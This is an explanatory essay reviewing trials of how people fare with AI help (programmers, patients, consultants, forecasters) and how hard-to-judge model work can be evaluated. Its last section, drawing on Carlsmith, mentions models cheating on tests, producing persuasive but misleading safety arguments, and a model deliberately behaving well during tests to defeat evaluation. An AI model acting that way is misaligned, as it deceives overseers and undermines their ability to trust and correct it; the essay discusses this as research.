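
An early trial counted people's effort as well as the quality of the answers. In 2022, Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues, in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, randomly divided volunteers into two groups. One group of 36 wrote prompts for GPT-3 and rated its replies, while 34 others did the same tasks by hand. For n similar tasks, the two costs are

by hand: n · (L + βG)

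with the model: αD + n · (L′ + γ(W + U) + δV)

- L and L′ are how far the answers fall short, from 0 for the most useful to 1 for the least.
- G is the time it takes to do one task by hand.
- D is the time it takes to work out how to prompt the model.
- W is the time it takes to write each prompt.
- U is the time it takes to find the answer in the reply.
- V is the time it takes to check the answer.

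The Greek letters set how much each kind of effort counts. D appears only once, so a good prompt is worth the effort if the person can reuse it.

| Task | Shortfall with GPT-3 | Shortfall by hand | Quicker way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a discounted price | 0.61 | 0.31 | By hand |
| Emailing a customer about an investment | 0.59 | 0.38 | By hand |
| Suggesting a dish from given ingredients | 0.35 | 0.35 | By hand |
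| Writing a song for a two-year-old | 0.47 | 0.47 | No clear difference |

The song was the only task on which people did about as well with GPT-3 as without it. Even on that task, GPT-3 could fail to follow a request. Given a prompt for a song about a skateboarding cat and a dog with a ball, it produced no song and continued with "This is your chance to be creative!"

The volunteers rated their own results, which makes the comparison less certain. For the dish, people gave only a name, while GPT-3 often wrote a whole recipe that called for ingredients they didn't have. Moreno Casares and colleagues expected the results to change as models became more accurate and users learned how to prompt them.

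### A slowdown among experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial with 16 programmers. They had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. They listed real tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing a program that treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence.

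The programmers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the programmer could use AI for that task. If so, the programmer could choose any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The programmers defined the tasks in advance, so they couldn't look more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. The finished work also went through their projects' usual review, which limited how much time anyone could save by doing a worse job.

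Over 246 tasks, S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the researchers adjusted it because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, according to the programmers' forecasts. The table shows the results for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
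| Programmers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The study was too small to confirm any single explanation. Becker and colleagues also note that AI might speed up programmers considerably on a new project or on code they don't know.

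### The difficulty of repeating the trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

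Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20. If the programmer leaves the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial finds no effect.

Other problems came up after the coin flip. One programmer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

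*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds speedups from 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the programmer, compared with 6% overall. One estimate, deliberately skewed upwards to explore the effect of the missing tasks and people, is 20%. It can't replace the missing data, because nobody timed the tasks that programmers held back.

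The same problem may have affected the original trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. They also left out large, open-ended tasks because these were harder to describe than well-defined ones. METR's trials may therefore be least informative about the most ill-defined work.

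METR is considering other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from holding any back, though the tasks would no longer be their own work. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would also make them less likely to hold tasks back, but even more people might refuse to take part.

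### Why feeling helped is weak evidence

The programmers in the 2025 trial were good at judging how long tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Yet they were wrong about whether AI made them faster, even after weeks of using it. To judge that, they had to compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken otherwise. They couldn't measure this by repeating the task, because they would already have learned from doing it once.

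Participants may also have mistaken ease for speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and screen recordings showed that participants were idle for a somewhat higher share of their time when they could use it. Many kept using Cursor after the study. Reduced effort is a real benefit, but it isn't the time saving they reported. Similarly, later participants refused to work without AI, which shows that they value it but not how much faster it makes them.

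METR (2026) called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence because they are cheap and can address questions that would be very hard to study otherwise. Their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

One person's gain can also create work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual programmers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data don't come from a randomized experiment, so AI may not be the only cause. Programmers' own reports of working faster may miss this extra work, because they may not know how long their colleagues spent on reviews.

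### Medical decisions by members of the public

OpenAI's HealthBench grades replies to health questions but doesn't test whether people make better decisions after reading them. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a trial with 1,298 people in the UK, published in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The trial used models from 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. Participants had to decide what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

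The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the last group searched the web or relied on what they knew. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
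| Model named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

In their final answers, participants with a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high for participants without a model. If model users had succeeded exactly a third of the time, the others would have succeeded about 47% of the time. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, with 43% of all answers correct, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

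The table shows that much of the loss came before participants made any decision. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of these the participant supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

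Participants then had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models' replies contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. In participants' final answers, 39% of the conditions were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant trusted a model because it "seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions, so at least some people without medical training had a way to check them.

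Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% on topics where their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and how often they did so was unrelated to how often real people did. Simulated patients may describe symptoms more completely than people who don't know which ones matter.

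The participants weren't ill, and the scenarios covered common conditions that people may recognise without help. Someone with a rare disease might gain more from a model, but someone in pain might find it even harder to describe their symptoms.

### Consultants in 2023

A trial with an older model, the April 2023 version of GPT-4, found large benefits on one set of tasks and harm on another task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) reports the trial, which studied 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group worked without GPT-4, one used it, and one used it after seeing advice on how to write prompts.

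About half of the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as suggesting ten shoe ideas for a neglected sport and writing a press release. The others advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with people at the company, which they also had, changed what the figures meant.

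| | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand: coherence of the argument, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Consultants with GPT-4 also worked faster in both parts. The advice on prompting seemed to lead to more wrong recommendations about the brand, though this difference could be due to chance.

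The shoe tasks had no right answers, so the researchers relied on graders. In the main results, quality improved by about 30% to 34%. People with experience in shoe design later rated the creativity of the ideas from the first task and found a smaller improvement of 12% to 14%. The size of the benefit therefore depends partly on who judges it.

The harm was visible only because the brand task had a right answer. Graders who didn't know which brand was correct gave higher marks to arguments written with GPT-4, even when the recommendation was wrong. If the researchers had used only these marks, they would have concluded that GPT-4 helped with both kinds of task. Such marks may be all an evaluator has on an ill-defined task.

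Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the shoe tasks because GPT-4 did well on them, and designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would fail it without guidance. The trial therefore shows that professionals can adopt a model's mistake even in their own field, but it doesn't measure how often such tasks come up in their ordinary work.

### What people think a model knows

People could avoid these mistakes if they could tell when a model is likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers. Users normally don't see the models' probabilities.

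One measure, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |confidence_m − accuracy_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a reader gives 30 answers a 90% chance of being right and 10 answers a 50% chance. If 18 of the 30 and 5 of the 10 are right, the error is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0, or 0.225. A perfectly calibrated reader would score 0. The participants had much larger errors than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because they trusted the answers too much.

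The researchers also calculated the chance that a correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. Random ratings would give 0.5 and perfect judgement would give 1.

| | From the model's own probabilities | From people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia questions | 0.78 | 0.59 |

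The models' probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure" and more if it began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at spotting wrong answers.

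This supports flagging the doubtful titles in a reading list, as long as the flags match the model's uncertainty. But better estimates didn't lead to better answers. When participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The warning would be more useful to a reader who can look up a doubtful title in a library catalogue.

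### How many errors do people miss?

In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured miss rates of 41% to 70% on reading questions, using small models and strict time limits. In 2026, other researchers measured miss rates by planting errors in a model's output.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and access to an AI assistant. Hidden instructions randomly made the assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the assistant followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time (the miss rate), according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. People could choose whether to ask, so those who did may have been the least sure of their own answers.

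Another of the experiments, with 450 people, tested whether people would check more carefully if they had a reason to. Half of them received 20 cents for a correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost, so they still failed to reject 58% of it. The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. This matters because an employer can pay for careful work on an ill-defined task, such as planning a garden, but nobody can tell people immediately that their plan is wrong.

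Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged teaching videos and said how much they agreed with an AI system's assessments, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors (55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. At these overall rates, the first idea the student accepted in the school project example would have a 71% chance of being bad.

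The experts' misses did less damage than this suggests, because they had their own ratings and seldom changed them. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. This protected them from most of the AI's mistakes, but they also made little use of its correct assessments. Someone who starts from a blank page has no prior judgement to protect them from the AI's mistakes.

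*Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary advice on a plan. Students received eight AI suggestions for their own proposals, four sound and four flawed. One of the flawed suggestions drew a conclusion that didn't follow from the results. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion, and another 65 to accept or reject each one without giving a reason. Because the researchers planted the flaws, they can compare how often each group missed them and test whether writing reasons helps people catch them.

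Warning people that models make mistakes is unlikely to be enough, because many already know this and knowing it doesn't help them work out which answers are wrong. In a May 2025 survey, 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, according to *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026).

### What predicts a benefit?

The trials differ in their tasks, users, models and measures, so comparing them gives only tentative answers. The consultant study is the most informative about how the task affects the results, because similar people used the same model for both kinds of work.

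Models seem to help more when the request contains everything that matters. A consultant could ask for ten shoe ideas in one sentence, but the patients left out symptoms, and the programmers' projects depended on knowledge that nobody had written down. Ill-defined tasks often depend on details like these. For example, someone asking for help with a shared garden might not mention that the neighbours' last one failed because two families fell out. Supplying the information isn't always enough, though. In the brand task, GPT-4 had the interview notes and still tended to reach the wrong conclusion.

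It also helps if users can recognise a good answer. The consultants could tell whether a shoe idea was promising, but the patients could hardly tell relevant conditions from irrelevant ones.

Skill at the task is a less consistent guide to who benefits. The weaker consultants gained most from GPT-4 on the shoe tasks, and METR's programmers slowed down more on tasks they knew well, which suggests that beginners benefit most. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of small businesses in Kenya in which AI advice helped the stronger owners and harmed the weaker ones. Skill at checking, which is central to Huang and colleagues' model, might explain the difference, because a person can be slow at a task but good at spotting mistakes in it. None of these trials measured the two skills separately.

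A model's accuracy when working alone poorly predicts how well people do with it. Llama 3 named relevant conditions better than Command R+ when given the full scenarios, but no better in conversation with people. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which a model did well alone, but 50 physicians did not diagnose significantly better with it than with their usual resources.

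### Do these results apply to current models?

The specific successes and failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 are out of date. A current model might well solve the brand task from the instructions and files alone, and current coding agents can do much more than the tools METR's programmers used in early 2025. METR now thinks AI probably speeds programmers up, so the 19% slowdown it measured is poor evidence about programming today.

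The findings about people may stay true for longer than those about models, but the errors people miss will do less harm as models improve. If a model's answers are wrong 20% of the time and users miss 80% of the errors, they accept a wrong answer in 16% of cases. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, this falls to 1.6%, as long as users check as carefully as before. They might check less carefully after a long run of correct answers.

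Greater accuracy doesn't help if the user leaves out the symptom that matters. A newer model might ask for it, as a doctor would, and repeating the medical trial could show whether it does. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users.

Trials with people also take a long time. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and their study appeared in 2026. As a partial solution, Moreno Casares and colleagues published the prompts their volunteers wrote, so that other researchers could give them to newer models and evaluate only the replies. This would show whether a new model answers the same requests better, but people now write different prompts, and nobody is there to answer if the model replies with a question.

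## What can be measured when even experts cannot judge?

A controlled trial needs a measurable result. Suppose a town council asks a model whether the town will still need its second primary school in 2050. The council must decide this year whether to repair the building, and even a demographer may not be able to tell whether the model's answer is good or merely plausible.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes a similar difficulty in research. Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work that people have to evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or proof can settle the question in time. The main examples are philosophy, predictions about the future and some political debates. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists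 could check its mathematics and its predictions.

Researchers have tried several substitutes for expert judgment. They check a model's answers for contradictions, compare the answers with later events, use questions with known answers to test ways of working with a model, or check whether other models give the same answers.

### Answers that can't all be true

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes looking for sets of answers that break a rule of logic. For example, a model breaks one if it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a lower chance of surviving the group stage.

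The council could check its model in the same way. Suppose the model gives these answers to three separate questions:

- There is a 40% chance that the number of children in the town will fall by a third by 2050.
- If it does, there is a 50% chance that the school will close.
- There is a 30% chance that both will happen.

The rule is

P(A) · P(B if A) = P(A and B)

and 0.4 × 0.5 is 0.2, not 0.3. At least one answer must be wrong. The council can establish this without knowing anything about birth rates, but it can't tell which answer to correct.

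Fluri and colleagues found many such contradictions in the models of 2023. When they asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't, the sum of the two answers differed from 100% by more than 20 percentage points in 11% of cases. The method also works for decisions without probabilities. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

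Passing a check proves much less than failing one. The council's model would have passed if its third answer had been 20%, but a model that answered 90%, 90% and 81% would also have passed, and it would have given the council the opposite advice. Carlsmith similarly argues that a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi is good evidence if the suspect couldn't have made it up, but that a more capable suspect might have made it up.

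A system can fail a check and still be useful. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than people do, yet Fluri and colleagues found rare positions where rotating or mirroring the board, which makes no difference to the game, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether more consistent models also make better forecasts. They measured a contradiction by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by exploiting it. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to the event not happening, the measure is

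V = −2 · ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This value is 0 when p and q add up to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, while 89% and 1% give about 0.06, although both sums are ten points away from 100%. The second contradiction is worse because it implies that the same event has both an 11% chance and a 1% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, scored 0.01 or more on 58% of pairs based on questions from forecasting sites.

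To measure accuracy, Paleka and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average over all forecasts of

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Models that broke the rule in the school example more often also tended to forecast worse. These contradictions correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For contradictions between forecasts of an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast slightly worse. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few forecasters, and part of the correlation may arise because stronger models are better at both forecasting and avoiding contradictions.

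They also built a program that asked a model related questions and adjusted its forecasts to agree with one another. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program used, but it didn't reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate. A developer who trained a model to pass these checks might therefore get a more consistent model whose forecasts were no better. Even a model that answered 50% to every question would pass several of the checks.

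### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but one outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 80%. The first has the better (lower) expected Brier score, 0.24 against 0.28. But if the event happens, as it probably will, the second will score better. An evaluator needs many questions to tell the two apart, and the council is deciding about only one school.

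*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) uses questions from forecasting tournaments to compare a team of ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
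| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time. The professionals still did better individually, with four of them ahead of every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result from a different test, which compared models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

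This is strong evidence that models can be useful forecasters, because no judge had to find their reasoning convincing. But it mostly concerns questions that resolve quickly. Typical examples in *FutureEval spring results* (2026) are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in three months and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment objects that some of ForecastBench's questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike the novel problems with little data that its clients bring. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the objection applies to the council's question too, because a model that predicts next quarter's car deliveries well may not be good at predicting what a town will be like in 2050.

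The advice can also change the outcome, a problem that Fluri and colleagues raise for forecasts in general. If the council closes the school because a model predicts fewer children, young families may move away and make the prediction come true. Conversely, a warning will look wrong if it leads people to prevent the disaster.

### Testing the method on questions with known answers

An evaluator who can't wait decades to learn whether a model's answers were right can instead test how well people get reliable answers out of a model on questions that experts can already mark. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed an experiment of this kind, known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without asking experts or reading anything the experts have written.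 The experts then check how well the non-experts did. If a technique for getting good answers works reliably in these tests, people might later use it on questions that no expert can answer.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without a chat model. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a story of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

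| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone, unlike the members of the public in the medical trial. They had some advantages over that group. The questions were complete, there were only four options, and participants saw the right answer after each question, which helped them learn which ways of using the model worked. One good technique was to ask about each option in a new conversation, which exposed contradictions in the model's reasoning.

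The answers were still too unreliable for important decisions. When Bowman and colleagues combined four participants' answers to each exam question, 84 of the 100 combined answers reached the highest confidence level, 99%, but only 81% of those 84 were right. The researchers also left out the best participant in each group, who had done better alone than the model. The experiment needed people who lacked the model's abilities, but leaving out the strongest participants made it harder to notice when the model didn't help.

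Success on such questions may not carry over to conceptual ones. Participants found the model more helpful with facts than with interpretation. When they asked it for a story's message, for example, it tended to invent things or rely on weak hints in the text. Of the questions in the test, these interpretive ones were the most like the council's.

Carlsmith suggests ways to bring the tests closer to conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether a technique helps people find the ones they had missed. They could also ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. Philosophers often agree about whether an argument is new or an objection is strong, even if they disagree about the conclusion. But Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if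 they split up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. Experts may be in the same position when evaluating work far beyond their own.

### When models agree

Asking several models the same question is cheap and quick, and it can be done on any subject. It works well when the models make independent mistakes. In that case, if five models each answer 64% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the majority will be right about 75% of the time.

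Different models often make similar mistakes. In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models with web search to predict each of the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before it began. All six predicted the same result in 76% of matches, but their average accuracy across the tournament was only 63.9%. Using the majority prediction raised this to 65.4%, a gain of one or two matches. All six predicted too few draws, between 8 and 14 each, when there were 27.

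The models usually picked the bookmaker's favourite, a strategy that would have been right 64.4% of the time. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found the same dependence on betting odds in four AI agents. The agents made the same top pick in 92% of matches, and their probabilities followed the betting market's almost exactly, so they are close to a single source because they had all read the same odds.

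They disagreed on only eight matches, all with betting odds close to even. A user can therefore treat disagreement as a sign that a question is uncertain, though here the odds already showed that.

Adding more models can make the combined answer worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the ten best. But an evaluator needs a record of past performance to choose the best bots, and no such record exists for a question about 2050.

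A model can also score another model's text without giving a verdict on it. Friedland, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PPLqa*, use

|PPL(question and answer) − PPL(answer)|

where PPL, or perplexity, is higher the harder a separate model finds a text to predict. A smaller difference counts as a better answer. When the researchers compared two models' answers to 200 questions, the score picked the same answer as human readers 59% of the time and the same answer as Claude 3 Sonnet 67% of the time. The formula doesn't check the answer against the world, so a familiar falsehood could score well. The models are old, but newer models could share a familiar falsehood too.

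### What does useful writing feedback show?

Many people find models useful for work that is hard to judge, but this may not show that models are good at such work. A LessWrong commenter raises this doubt in *"Messy" tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks*. The commenter got helpful feedback from models on a fairly complex philosophical piece, and wondered whether this showed that models' abilities extend to tasks where success is hard to verify.

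The commenter concludes that it probably didn't. Writers like feedback for complicated reasons, and it is impressive that a model can predict what a particular writer will like without training on them. But it is easy to find out whether the writer likes the feedback. It is much harder to check whether the philosophical piece achieves its purpose, which is to give readers more informed and sensible views. A model can become good at making suggestions that seem reasonable without becoming good at making ones that serve this purpose. The commenter accepts that the two skills are probably correlated, but thinks the correlation could be weak, or even negative in some contexts.

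As with the student's project ideas, how much a writer's approval proves depends on the miss rate, which is the share of bad suggestions the writer would also approve. The commenter's argument is strongest when this rate is unknown, as it usually is in philosophy.

Even when experts cannot judge a whole piece of writing, some feedback on it is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. If a model finds that the fourth paragraph contradicts the first, the writer can confirm this by rereading both, even if the contradiction was difficult to find. This shows real skill at part of the task, but it doesn't show whether the model can identify the objections that matter most, or whether the finished piece will leave readers with better views. The writer could test some of this by giving different versions to different readers and asking what they understood, but deciding whose views are more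 sensible would raise the original problem again.

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) questions the idea that a task is permanently hard to verify. In it, 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce an AI safety experiment and were marked against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but the models had met more and more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. The early attempts were so poor that the task would have seemed impossible to grade, which is a good reason to look for partial progress before deciding that a task can't be measured. This doesn't refute the commenter, because somebody could write the 14 requirements from a correct version of the experiment, but nobody can write such a list for a sensible view of a disputed philosophical question.

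### When models advise on AI safety research

Carlsmith's essay considers alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Mistaking plausible work for good work in this field could be disastrous. Carlsmith expects that it could take a huge amount of this research to make AI systems safe once they are far more capable than people, and that there may be little time to do it. Models could do much of this research quickly, but only if people can tell whether it is good.

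Evaluating research is easiest when the research aims to improve a clear number, such as how often a model cheats on its tests. It is harder in ordinary experimental science, but scientists have often reached agreement by testing predictions. Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual alignment research, such as deciding which dangers to plan for or whether a collection of evidence shows that a system is safe. People have often failed to agree on such questions.

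This can go wrong even if the model intends no harm. It might produce work that appeals to its evaluators' biases, or the evaluators might not know how to judge the work. In most research, such a failure wastes time and money. But if the error is in the argument that a powerful system is safe to release, Carlsmith warns that people may not get a second chance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even models with no hidden aims could produce compelling safety assessments that are catastrophically misleading.

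Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic, and proposes automating the experimental research first. Models could then run many experiments on ways to evaluate harder work, including tests like sandwiching. Researchers could also study how a model produced an answer, not just the answer itself. For example, they could train a model on easy problems and see whether it stays reliable on harder ones that they can still check. If it did, they would have some reason to trust it on problems slightly too hard for them to check. A model that deliberately behaved well during the tests would defeat this method.

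A commenter on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that work on making AI more capable can rely on objective measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. If so, models might speed up capabilities work much more than alignment work, however hard people try to prevent it. Carlsmith agrees that alignment may be harder to evaluate, but expects companies to put a lot of effort into the problem because many other valuable tasks, such as business strategy, are also hard to evaluate. That effort will help only if it arrives in time and the methods that work for business strategy also work for safety arguments.
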